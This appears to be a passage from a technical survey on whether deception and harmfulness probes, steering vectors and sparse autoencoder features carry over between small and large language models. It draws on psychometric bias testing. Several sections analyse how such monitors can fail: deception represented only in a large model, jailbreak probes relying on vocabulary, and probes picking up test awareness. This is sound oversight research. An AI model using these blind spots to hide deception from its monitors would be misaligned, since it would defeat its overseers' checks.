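A count of flags is a rough measure of the construct, especially with only four other detectors, so impact can look like DIF. Suppose 10% of a small model's responses are lies and 50% of a large model's are. In both models, half of the lies and a tenth of the honest responses get exactly two flags from the other detectors. Lies then make up 36% of the small model's two-flag responses and 83% of the large model's. A probe that works identically in both models would flag far more of the large model's responses in this stratum. Item curves reduce the problem because they condition on the latent variable instead of the count, but they still need something to fix the scale.

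The anchors do that job, and Wallin and Huang show what happens when one is badly chosen. Their example has five items, which could equally be five detectors. In the second group, the log odds of a positive answer are higher by 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 than they should be. If the researcher uses the fifth item as the anchor, the shifts appear to be −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and the second group's average on the construct comes out 0.8 too high. The three unbiased items now look biased, and the most biased item looks unbiased. As in the questionnaire examples, the researcher can't detect the mistake from the data.

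Researchers who don't know which items are sound often use purification, which Zwick (2012) discusses as "criterion refinement" in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*. They match on all the items, remove those that show DIF, match again on the rest, and repeat until the set stops changing. But they can't build a good matching score without knowing which items are biased, and they need a matching score to find those items.

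This circularity does little harm when few items are biased. But suppose the shifts are 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, and the researcher removes any item that differs from the average of the matching set by more than 0.3. The average shift is 0.4, so the first round removes the two unbiased items and the one with the largest shift. The remaining two items both have a shift of 0.6, so neither looks biased. The two unbiased items now look biased by about −0.6, and further rounds never restore them.

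Another approach is to choose the scale that minimizes the sum of the shifts' absolute values, which sets the median shift to zero. This gives the right answer in Wallin and Huang's example, where three of the five items are sound, but not when only two are.

Both methods are poorly suited to probes. Probes trained on similar data tend to share mistakes, so most of a set could easily shift in the same direction. The set is also small, and *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) warns that with few anchors the result may depend on which ones a researcher uses. This is another reason to anchor on the judge model, as the proposed design does.

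For harmful requests, anchors aren't needed if both models read the same prompts, because each prompt can be its own stratum. α then reduces to the number of prompts flagged only in the small model divided by the number flagged only in the large one. This doesn't work for deception when each model writes its own responses.

### DIF in language-model benchmarks

Several groups have run DIF tests on benchmark questions, with models as the respondents. The largest analysis, *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), compared five model families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) on five benchmarks, with 1,823 to 5,000 models per benchmark. Most of the models were versions uploaded by many different people and organisations.

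Zheng and Yang estimated how well each model should do on each question, without using the family labels. They allowed for up to 128 dimensions of ability so that a family's general strength in law, for example, wouldn't produce DIF on every legal question. They then measured how far each family's performance still differed from these estimates.

To check whether the effects were real, they split the uploaders into two halves and repeated the estimates in each. They also rescored the models on the half of the questions with the least DIF, and counted how often this reversed the order of two models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other. For comparison, they did the same with random halves of the questions that had a similar mix of topics and difficulty.

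| Benchmark | Correlation of family effects between halves | Close pairs reversed, low-DIF questions | Close pairs reversed, random questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.41 | 47% | 19% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.59 | 42% | 25% |
| MMLU | 0.50 | 41% | 16% |
| HellaSwag | 0.31 | 31% | 11% |
| WinoGrande | 0.47 | 34% | 35% |

The family effects replicate only moderately. Of the questions in the top fifth for DIF in one half, 32% to 39% were also in the top fifth in the other half, compared with the 20% expected by chance. A single analysis therefore does not reliably show which questions are affected.

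The overall rankings hardly changed, with only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families switching places. In four of the five benchmarks, though, the order of close pairs depended heavily on which questions were counted. Differences between families don't explain all of this, because close pairs within one family also reversed about ten points more often than with random questions. A more standard method of adjusting for ability reduced the excess reversals over random questions from 17–29 points to 8–23.

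The causes remain unclear. Two language models labelled 250 high-DIF questions and 250 matched ones for features such as spatial or temporal content, and no feature reliably distinguished the high-DIF questions. The cause may be less visible, such as a model's tendency to do better on questions with particular correct answers. Luo and colleagues estimated this tendency for each model and how much it contributes to the model's score. A detector that relies on yes/no questions could pick up a similar tendency.

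Another possibility is that some of the prompts scored differently are mislabelled. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched the answers of 114 models for questions on which abler models were less likely to agree with the answer key. A panel of strong models judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had wrong labels. In a probe study, a prompt labelled harmless might contain a danger that only the large model recognises, in which case the large model's probe would be right to flag it.

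### Is equal ability well defined?

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, the source of the high DIF rates mentioned earlier, calls matching on ability "ill-defined" when the groups are language versions of one benchmark, because the language changes how well models do. If a model solves 80% of the problems in English and 50% in Swahili, we could say that its mathematical ability is the same and every problem is harder in Swahili, or that it has less ability in Swahili.

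The paper still tests for DIF, using as anchors the quarter of problems whose difficulty rankings varied least across languages. This approach is sensible, but it isn't the only option. It attributes the general loss to ability and counts only departures from that loss as DIF. Problems that all became harder together would keep their rankings and could be chosen as anchors.

By this measure, DIF is common. In the general knowledge test, it affects 21% of questions in Spanish and 69% in Swahili. The average problem in the mathematics benchmark shifted by 1.14 in log odds, or about 2.7 on the ETS scale. Maeda and Lu report that only 6% of some 42,000 school exam questions reached a D of 1 in either direction between girls and boys. The difference is large even considering that the exam writers had tried to avoid bias and that the estimates for language models rest on only about 100 models,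 which makes them noisier and inflates the average shift.

Probes have a similar ambiguity. Two models given the same prompt are equal on the construct only if harmfulness is a property of the request. If the probe is supposed to measure how harmful the model represents the request to be, the large model may represent the same request as more harmful than the small one does. Researchers have to decide which meaning of harmfulness they intend before they match the models on it.

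### What carries over to probes

The benchmark results suggest that DIF on a few kinds of prompt will rarely reverse a large difference between two models but could easily reverse a small one. The effect depends on how common those prompts are. In the invented example, the probe flagged alarming prompts 14.5 percentage points more often in the large model. These prompts would add 0.3 points to the difference between the models' overall flag rates if they made up 2% of a service's traffic, and more than 4 points if they made up 30% of a test set.

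Probe researchers have one advantage, which is that they can collect thousands of responses per model. They can therefore afford to repeat each test on a second half of the data, as Zheng and Yang did. These kinds of text seem most worth testing:

- Role-play. A large model may treat a scenario as fiction when a small one takes it at face value, and deception probes are known to flag harmless fiction.
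- Refusals. A model that says it "can't" help often could, so a deception probe may react to the wording, and developers may train small and large models to refuse in different words. Refusals also need splitting by type. In Stewart and colleagues' data, the tendency to refuse direct harmful requests correlated 0.79 with the tendency to refuse requests inside a longer scenario, but only 0.45 with the tendency to refuse to reproduce copyrighted text. They suggest that the copyright results depend mostly on what a model has memorised, which probably increases with size.
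- Alarming but harmless wording. Distillation alone was enough to raise the flag rate on such prompts, as the last section described.
- Long reasoning. Many probes average over tokens, and an average over more tokens varies less. If token scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 5, the average would have a standard deviation of 1 over 25 tokens and 0.25 over 400. A threshold of 2 would then flag 2.3% of short honest responses and almost no long ones. Real token scores are correlated, which weakens the effect, but two models that reason at different lengths could still get different flag rates.
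- Text that shows awareness of being tested. In Manek's Qwen models, the layer that best separated tests from real use was near the end of the small networks and near the start of the large ones. A deception probe that reads a middle layer might therefore pick up this awareness in one model and not in the other.

Running five detectors on the five kinds of text takes 25 tests, so about one would show DIF by chance at the 5% level. Each kind also needs a comparison set that differs only in the feature being tested. For alarming wording, the set could be the same requests in calm language, such as "How do I stop a Python process?" instead of "How do I kill a Python process?"

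## Can a probe be carried from a small model to a large one?

Retraining a probe on the large model adds differences to its scores. Researchers can avoid these by fitting a map between the two models' activations and using it to apply the small model's probe to the large model. Experiments so far have mostly covered sentiment, harmful text and true or false statements, which are easier to label than deception.

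### Fitting the map

Both models read the same unlabelled texts. For each text, the researcher records an activation vector h from the small model and g from the large one. An affine map, which is a matrix plus a constant offset, then predicts one from the other: h ≈ Tg + t. Ridge regression chooses T and t to minimise

Σ |h − Tg − t|² + α|T|²

where the sum runs over the texts, |T|² is the sum of the squared entries of T, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because a map from 5,120 to 2,048 dimensions has more than 10 million entries, enough to fit a great deal of noise.

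Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted such maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used 6,400 Wikipedia sentences, each once in full and once cut off halfway, and chose α on another 3,200 texts. The models split text into different tokens, so Sadeghi and Becker recorded only the last token of each text, which falls on the same word in all three.

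Whether the map works can depend on the texts used to fit it. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, carried probes from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-3B. With a map fitted on film reviews, the sentiment probe had an AUROC of 0.966, but the toxicity probe had only 0.596. With a map fitted on messages to a chatbot, some of them toxic, the toxicity probe reached 0.902. The regression can only learn how two models correspond along directions in which the texts vary. It also needs many texts. The average AUROC of five carried probes was 0.73 with 100 texts and 0.84 with 20,000.

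### Why a probe and a steering direction need different maps

Rearranging the first section's formula for a mapped probe gives

w·(Tg + t) + b = (Tᵀw)·g + (w·t + b)

so the probe's weights on the large model are Tᵀw, where Tᵀ is the transpose of T. The probe travels from small to large, but its weights come from the map that runs from large to small.

A steering direction is a vector δ that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make its answers more positive. Carrying it requires a second map, g ≈ Uh + u. If the small model's activation moves from h to h + δ, the predicted activation of the large model moves by

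U(h + δ) + u − (Uh + u) = Uδ

so a steering direction travels by the forward map, and the offset cancels.

The two rules can give very different vectors. Suppose each model has two numbers per token, and the large model's first number is always 10 times the small model's, while its second is always a tenth of the small model's. A probe with weights (1, 1) must become (0.1, 10) to keep giving the same scores, but a push of (1, 1) becomes (10, 0.1). If the probe were carried by the forward map, its score would depend almost entirely on the first number. The rules agree for every vector only when the map is a rotation or reflection.

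Activations differ greatly in scale between model families. Sadeghi and Becker measured the average variance of a single activation among texts with the same label. It was about 0.01 in the Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in the Gemma model, which means standard deviations of about 0.1 and 60 to 80. For a change of one standard deviation in one activation to move the score by one point, the weight must be about 10 in Llama but only about 0.014 in Gemma. The penalty on large weights therefore restrains a retrained probe far more in Llama than in Gemma.

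A difference in scale that was the same in every direction would leave a carried probe's AUROC unchanged, so the damage comes from scale differing more in some directions than in others, as in the two-number example. Sadeghi and Becker carried probes into Gemma and measured their performance above chance (AUROC minus 0.5) as a percentage of that of Gemma's own probes. The probes scored 86% to 91% when carried by the correct rule and −10% to 17% when carried by the forward map.

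### Should a linear map exist?

Lee and Kondor start from two models of the same width that give every possible next token the same score on every text. A model computes these scores as Λh, where h is now its final-layer activation and Λ is a matrix with one row per token. If the other model has Λ* and h*, then Λ*h* = Λh. Now pick as many tokens as the models have dimensions, making sure that their rows in Λ* are linearly independent. Keeping only those rows turns the equation into Vh* = Lh, where V is a square matrix with an inverse, so

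h* = V⁻¹Lh

The two models' final activations thus differ only by a linear map, or by an affine one if the scores include constant offsets.

Linear probes work well here because a linear function of Ah + c is also a linear function of h. For any linear probe on one model, some linear probe on the other computes the same score. Lee and Kondor also prove a converse. If a finite-dimensional space of continuous score functions stays the same under every invertible affine change of coordinates, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are the degree-one case. However, the theorem only covers which probes exist, and training with the usual penalty on large weights may not find the matching probe.

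A map between models only has to match the part of the activation that affects the probes' scores. If W is the matrix whose rows are the weights of k probes, then any change v in the activation with Wv = 0 leaves all k scores the same, and the map can ignore it. The part that remains has at most k dimensions. Lee and Kondor prove that if two sets of probes can compute the same scores on the same inputs, then the parts of the activations that affect those scores match exactly under a linear map, even when the models have different widths.

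Neither theorem applies directly to a small and a large model. Their outputs differ, and under the first theorem's assumptions, models of different widths can't produce identical scores, because the table of scores for all tokens and texts has a rank equal to the model's width. Most probes also read middle layers, and the argument about the final layer doesn't extend to them. The second theorem allows different widths but assumes that both models support the same scores, which a comparison across sizes has to establish.

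The approximate versions replace these assumptions with measurable quantities. For the final layer, let ε be the root-mean-square difference between the two models' score vectors. The second model's activations then differ from a linear function of the first's by at most ε/σ, where σ is the smallest factor by which the second model's Λ stretches any direction. If some direction hardly affects the next token, σ is tiny and the bound barely limits how much the models can differ along it. For sets of probes, the bound is δ/σ, where δ is how far the first model's probe scores are from the best linear combination of the second model's, and σ is now the smallest nonzero stretch of W. Near-duplicate probes make σ small and the bound loose.

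A further bound concerns thresholds. If the carried score has a root-mean-square error of e, the share of texts that end up on the other side of the threshold is at most

(share of texts within m of the threshold) + e²/m²

for any distance m. With e = 0.3 and 5% of texts within one point of the threshold, up to 14% could change sides. That is little comfort to a developer whose threshold is supposed to flag 1% of honest responses.

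### Running half of one model into half of another

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested maps between models of different sizes. They ran the early layers of one model, mapped the activations, and used the later layers of the other model to predict the next token. They trained the upward and downward maps together, with a penalty for failing to undo each other. The table gives the prediction loss, where lower is better.

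| Pair | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small | Large to small width and back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 70M, 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small, medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

Combining the small model's early layers with the large model's later layers never beat the small model alone. The combination came very close for GPT-2 but was much worse for Gemma. Evidently, the later layers of a large model can't make up for what the small model's early layers left out, at least not through a linear map.

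In the test reported in the last column, the large model's activations pass through a space of the small model's width and back, but none of the small model's layers run. The low losses therefore show that the activations compress well, but not that the small model would have computed the same information from the text.

Chen and colleagues also carried sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from a small model to a large one by mapping the large model's activation down, applying the small model's SAE, and mapping the reconstruction back up. From Gemma 2 2B to 9B, these SAEs left 21% to 42% of the variance unexplained. One reason is that a carried SAE can detect and write only within a subspace no larger than the small model's width. For Pythia, that is at most 512 of the 160M model's 768 dimensions. But training that started from the carried SAEs reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less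 computation than training from scratch.

### How well carried probes work

Sentiment probes transfer well between model sizes. Lee and Kondor trained a probe on film reviews with Pythia-70M and fitted the maps on 2,000 unlabelled texts. The carried probe had an AUROC of 0.846 on the 160M model and 0.875 on the 410M model, compared with 0.859 and 0.885 for newly trained probes. Lee and Kondor describe this as more than 98% recovery, but that figure is a ratio of raw AUROCs, which includes the 0.5 expected by chance. The carried probes kept 96% and 97% of the new probes' performance above chance. Chen and colleagues' transfer from Pythia-70M to 160M, mentioned in the first section, gave a similar average result over eight classification tasks.

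Lee and Kondor then carried probes from Qwen2.5-7B to smaller, larger and unrelated models, using about 21,000 different texts and no labels from the new model. The untrained model in the last column has the 7B model's architecture but random weights.

| Probe | Qwen 7B (source) | Qwen 3B | Qwen 14B | Mistral 7B | Untrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.955 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
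| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.926 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.781 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Content moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.857 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

The probes lost little performance when moved up to a 14B model or down to a 3B one. Changing the model family mattered more than doubling the model's size, though mostly for jailbreaking.

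### Steering directions lose more

Sadeghi and Becker compared both kinds of transfer between the same three models. Their truthfulness data were true and false answers to trick questions, and their sentiment data were positive and negative restaurant and shop reviews. Their steering direction was the average activation on one class minus the average on the other. They set the steering strength so that it changed predictions on neutral text by a fixed amount, and measured how far steering shifted the model's preference towards true answers or positive words.

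Across the 12 combinations of model pair and property, carried probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. Carried steering directions kept 44–93% of the effect of the target's own directions, and in 11 of the 12 cases this share was smaller than the probe's.

Part of that gap arises because AUROC changes little near its maximum, as in Tsatsos's study. A 30% loss of separation lowers an AUROC of 0.97 only to 0.906, which keeps 86% of the performance above chance. The carried probes kept 65–79% of their separation, still more than the steering directions in nine cases. The cases aren't independent, because they all come from three models. Those models have 8, 9 and 12 billion parameters, so the comparison tests differences in family more than differences in size.

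The maps may explain some of the lost steering, because they accounted for 48–70% of the variance in activations on held-out neutral text but only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A carried direction can also work without resembling the target model's own direction. Sadeghi and Becker carried a sentiment direction into Gemma in two cases. Its cosine with Gemma's own direction was −0.17 in one and −0.02 in the other, yet it had about 70% of that direction's effect.

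Evidence on steering large models with vectors from small ones is mixed. Chen and colleagues took vectors that switch Gemma 2 2B's replies from English to another language and carried them to Gemma 2 9B. For some languages the carried vector worked about as well as the 9B model's own, and for others it hardly worked. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, report more success with the same two models. In one of their examples, a carried vector made the 9B model continue an unrelated sentence with a story about a dog-catcher. They expect an affine map to exist between models that share a tokenizer and training data, a condition that Qwen and Mistral don't meet.

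### Comparison with test equating

Exam boards have a similar problem when different pupils sit different versions of an exam. They solve it by test equating, which converts marks on one version to the scale of the other. In the simplest method, the same pupils sit both versions, and the board matches the average and standard deviation of the marks. Shire and Kim used the same formula to rescale benign scores. When probes are mapped between models, the texts correspond to the pupils, and each model with its probe corresponds to a version of the exam.

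Unlike equating, ridge regression produces predictions that vary less than the values they predict. If the map explains half of the variance in a probe's score, the carried scores have at most √0.5 = 0.71 times the standard deviation of the originals. If the scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is two standard deviations above the average, the original probe flags 2.3% of texts, but the carried one flags only 0.2%. The carried probe therefore appears to have a smaller loading, even if both models treat the texts alike. Equating the carried scores afterwards would restore their spread but not the lost information. Studies that report only the AUROC would not show the narrower spread.

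The regression also makes the carried probe's average score over the fitting texts equal the small model's average, whatever the large model is like. Those texts therefore serve as the anchor. If the large model represented them as more harmful than the small model does, the map would remove that difference. As with the anchors discussed earlier, this one is easier to defend for harmful requests than for deception. When the large model lies, the small model only reads the lie, so the map learns to translate the state of a model that is lying into the state of one that is reading a lie.

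Exam boards also write both versions of an exam to the same specification before equating them. The same formula could convert history marks into mathematics marks, and no one could detect the mistake from the arithmetic alone.

### A surface cue transfers too

A successful transfer shows that the two models share some information that a linear probe can detect in both. That information may be a surface cue. If an instruction-pair probe scores obedient wrong answers as honest, even a perfect map will carry that fault to the next model.

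Lee and Kondor's data allow a partial check. They trained a classifier on word and word-pair frequencies alone and compared it with the probes carried from Qwen 7B to 3B. They then repeated the test on examples chosen so that both classes used similar vocabulary.

| Property | Word frequencies, ordinary test | Word frequencies, matched vocabulary | Carried probe, ordinary test | Carried probe, matched vocabulary |
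| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | 0.904 | 0.706 | 0.951 | 0.852 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.982 | 0.828 | 0.934 | 0.778 |
| Sentiment | 0.845 | 0.831 | 0.966 | 0.969 |

Word frequencies detect jailbreaks better than the carried probe does, and every jailbreak in the ordinary test contained at least one of 50 telltale words. With matched vocabulary, the carried jailbreaking probe lost about a third of its performance above chance, so some of what transferred between the models was probably vocabulary. The sentiment probe lost nothing with matched vocabulary, so it must rely on more than individual words.

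### What if the large model has directions that the small one lacks?

Bello and colleagues picture each model's activations as a projection of one large shared space of features. In simplified notation, let z be a text's position in that space. The small model keeps h = Sz and the large one keeps g = Lz. Their upward map is LS⁺, where S⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of S, and it predicts

LS⁺h = LS⁺Sz

The product S⁺S deletes whatever the small model has discarded, so the prediction equals Lz only if the large model doesn't use the deleted part either. The downward map is exact if the large model keeps everything that the small one keeps. A small model's probe could then be carried up to the large model and would reproduce the small model's scores exactly, but it would not detect anything that only the large model keeps.

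Qwen2.5-3B represents each token with 2,048 numbers, and Qwen2.5-14B uses 5,120. A linear map from the larger model to the smaller must ignore at least 3,072 dimensions, so a probe carried up through it from the 3B model can't read them, whatever the probe's weights. Those dimensions may or may not contain information about deception.

Suppose a large model's lies are either plain falsehoods or misleading omissions. It represents falsehoods along a direction that the small model shares, and omissions along one that the small model lacks. The carried probe scores falsehoods three standard deviations above honest responses, but scores omissions no differently from honest responses. If half of the lies are omissions, its AUROC is (0.983 + 0.5)/2 = 0.74. At a threshold with 1% false alarms, it catches 75% of the falsehoods and 1% of the omissions.

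If omissions make up only a tenth of the test set, the AUROC is 0.93, which most researchers would accept as good transfer. If the test set contains only lies that a small model can tell, the AUROC is 0.98 and the test does not reveal the gap.

Lee and Kondor propose measuring the share of a new probe's direction that lies within the span of an existing set of probes, with a low share as a warning of poor coverage. When they left sentiment out of a set of 11 probes, its share was 0.001. The sentiment probe scored 0.972 on Mistral when transferred with a map of the full activations, but fell to chance (0.490) when restricted to the directions covered by the other ten probes. The warning was wrong for jailbreaking, where the share was only 0.17 but the restricted probe reached 0.922. The measure uses only the source model's probes, so it can't detect a direction that exists only in the large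 model.

A more direct test would use the large model's residual, g − (Uh + u), the part of its activation that the map can't predict from the small model's activation on the same text. A researcher would train a probe on the residuals of honest and deceptive responses and test it on new ones. If the probe separated the new honest responses from the deceptive ones, the large model would contain linear information about deception that the map could not recover from the small one. A badly fitted map would give the same result, so the researcher should first try a property that both models clearly represent, such as sentiment. If a probe can also detect sentiment in the residuals, the researcher should refit the map on more or better texts before interpreting the result for deception.

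## Are the features found by sparse autoencoders the same at different sizes?

Researchers decide what a deception probe should detect before they train it, but they name SAE features only after training. So before asking whether a "deception" feature has the same loading in a 4B and a 27B model, they have to find out whether both dictionaries contain one. This is the configural question again, but without a list of constructs to start from.

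### How researchers match features

One way to match features is to run both models on the same text and correlate the activations of a feature in one model with those of a feature in the other, token by token. This works even if the models have different widths, as long as their tokens line up. Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) matched features of Gemma 2 2B and 9B this way in *Semantic Convergence*.

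Alternatively, researchers can compare features by the cosine similarity of their directions. This works directly for two SAEs trained on the same model. For models of different widths, they must first fit a map between the models' activations, and a poor map will hide real matches.

Both methods produce a table of similarities, which the researcher must turn into pairs. Suppose SAE A and SAE B have two features each:

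| | B1 | B2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Matching each feature in A to its nearest neighbour pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. Son and colleagues made one-to-one pairs by repeatedly matching the two most similar features still unpaired. Here that pairs A1 with B1, and leaves A2 with B2 at a similarity of 0.1. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity, which here pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, both at 0.8. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used this algorithm and found that it usually paired a feature with its nearest neighbour.

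Every method will find some partner for almost every feature, however bad, so researchers also need a cut-off. Many use 0.7.

### Factor congruence and its false matches

Psychologists have a similar problem when they run separate factor analyses on two groups and want to know whether a factor in one is the same as a factor in the other. The usual index is Tucker's congruence coefficient,

φ = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² · Σyᵢ²)

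where xᵢ and yᵢ are the loadings of item i on the two factors. This is the cosine between two lists of loadings. By a common rule of thumb, a value of 0.95 or more means that the factors are the same, and 0.85 to 0.94 means that they are fairly similar.

The coefficient can be high even for factors that differ a lot, because loadings on a questionnaire scale are usually all positive. For example, four items might have loadings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 in one group and 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 in the other. The most typical item in one group is the least typical in the other, yet φ is 1.24/1.41 = 0.88. SAE activations are never negative, so a cosine between two features' activations would be inflated in the same way. A Pearson correlation avoids this by subtracting each feature's average activation first.

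But correlations depend on the text that both models read. If every lie in that text comes from a role-play, a feature for lying in one model could correlate strongly with a feature for theatrical dialogue in the other.

Rotation can also create false matches. Psychologists often rotate one group's factors towards the other's before comparing them, and with enough factors and few items, even random numbers can then show high congruence. Fitting a map between two models, or training one dictionary for both, carries a similar risk.

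### How well do two SAEs of the same model match?

Retraining an SAE changes many of its features even when the model stays the same. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of Pythia-160M. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose matched features between the SAEs twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same match both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. By this standard, 42% of features were shared. When they compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in the other eight.

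Some of the features without a partner were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activity well. The feature assigned to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to fragments inside longer words.

Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. If an SAE trained on a small model also shared 30% of its features with one trained on Llama 3 8B, that would not be evidence that size matters, because two SAEs trained on the larger model overlap no more than that.

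The larger model may not have caused the lower figure. The Llama SAEs had 131,000 features, four times as many as the Pythia SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with more features shared a smaller proportion of them even on the same model. Longer training raised the proportion. Allowing more features to be active at once lowered it, and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found the same pattern. About 64% of features in that study were stable across seeds when 64 could be active at once, 56% when 128 could, and almost none when 256 could.

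Some of this instability is less serious than it looks. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features which don't reappear individually tend to lie in subspaces that do. For example, two sets of four perpendicular directions can span the same four-dimensional space without any cosine between the sets exceeding 0.5. At a cut-off of 0.7, none of the eight directions would have a match, although both sets can describe the same activations. Factor analysts call this rotational indeterminacy. The finding suggests comparing groups of features when single ones don't match.

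Son and colleagues compared the features of Gemma 2 2B and 9B as groups. After pairing the features, they used a measure that ignores rotation to see how well the two sets of directions aligned. The similarity was highest between middle layers, at 0.73, compared with 0.005 to 0.034 for random pairs. They conclude that the resemblance is not "an accident of size or training noise". Random pairs are a weak baseline, however. Without a second SAE for each model, we can't tell whether 0.73 is as high as the similarity between two SAEs trained on the same model or far below it. The average correlation between paired features was highest near the end of both models rather than in the middle.

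Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) provide the missing baseline in *SharedSAE*, though for models of similar size. They trained separate SAEs on four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, then found each feature's best match in the other models by comparing activations.

| What they matched | Median correlation of best matches |
| --- | --- |
| Single activations in different models, without an SAE | 0.14 |
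| SAE features in different models | 0.45 |
| SAE features in the same model, different seeds | 0.77 |

Retraining doesn't explain the gap between 0.45 and 0.77, so it reflects a difference between the models, although the 0.77 comes from a single pair of SAEs on the Qwen model. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for two sizes in one family, which would take at least two SAEs per model. If the two SAEs of a 4B model shared 45% of their features, those of a 27B model shared 30%, and SAEs from different models shared 28%, there would be little sign that size matters. If only 10% were shared across the models, the difference would be hard to explain by retraining.

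### Splitting and absorption

Even a perfectly reproducible SAE may divide a property differently in another model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes two ways this can happen. One is splitting, where one concept is divided among several features, and the other is absorption, where a specialised feature covers some of the cases that a broader feature would otherwise cover.

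In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) explain feature splitting with an example about pets. Suppose a model represents "pet", "dog" and "cat" along separate directions, and every text about a pet is about a dog or a cat. An SAE with room for one feature on this subject learns a general pet feature. With room for two, it does best with "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no feature responds to all pets. With room for three, it can learn all three directions, so it has a general pet feature again.

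They found this pattern in a real model's features for text that starts with the letter "a". The table shows how often the broadest of these features was active.

| Features in the SAE | Starts with "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of those cases instead. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many features at once as the largest one, so an overly strict limit on active features may explain the dip more than dictionary size does.

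In a standard example of absorption, which Paulo and Belrose also describe, a feature for words starting with "L" does not activate on "lion". The SAE has a separate "lion" feature and can use one fewer active feature by building "starts with L" into it.

Suppose a small and a large model read the same 1,000 responses, 100 of which are deceptive. The small model's SAE has one deception feature, which is active on all 100 deceptive responses. The large model's SAE has split that feature into three.

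| Feature | Responses where it is active | Correlation with the small model's feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small model, deception | 100 | 1 |
| Large model, lies in role-play | 50 | 0.69 |
| Large model, flattery | 30 | 0.53 |
| Large model, concealment | 20 | 0.43 |

With a cut-off of 0.7, the small model's deception feature has no match in the large model, and the researcher might conclude that the large model doesn't represent deception. One-to-one matching with a cut-off of 0.5 pairs the deception feature with the large model's role-play feature and leaves the other two large-model features unmatched. Those two then look like kinds of deception that only the large model represents.

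Comparing the matched pair would be worse, because the large model would seem to register half as much deception in identical text. Its role-play feature is active on 5% of responses, while the small model's feature is active on 10%. If every feature has a value of 2 when active, the matched feature's average over the deceptive responses is 2 in the small model and 1 in the large one, so the loading seems to have halved too. Adding up the large model's three features would fix both problems, but nobody knows in advance which features to add.

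Absorption would look more like differential item functioning (DIF). If a "fraud" feature in the large model had absorbed the general deception feature, the general feature would still activate on most lies but not on those involving fraud.

Every choice of dictionary size can also skew the comparison. If the larger model represents more concepts, giving both models' SAEs the same number of features may leave the larger model's SAE with too few. Increasing the number in proportion to the model's width, as Paulo and Belrose did, may change how finely the SAE splits concepts into separate features.

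### Which features persist?

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about large SAEs. In their theory, a model builds its representations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, and an SAE too small to hold them all learns the most common ones. The features in a small SAE should then reappear in every larger one. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, mainly for search. In SAEs with 4,096 features, 73% of the feature directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match in all five larger SAEs, which had up to 131,072 features. Matching features by activation instead of direction gave 60% and 66%.

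Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across SAEs trained on different collections of text, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

These matches are a real finding, because nothing in the training pushed the separate SAEs to agree. But they show only that features are stable across dictionaries of one model. When Peng and colleagues compared the largest SAEs of the two embedding models, about 11,000 of 131,072 features (8%) matched at a correlation threshold of 0.7, and about 21% matched at 0.5.

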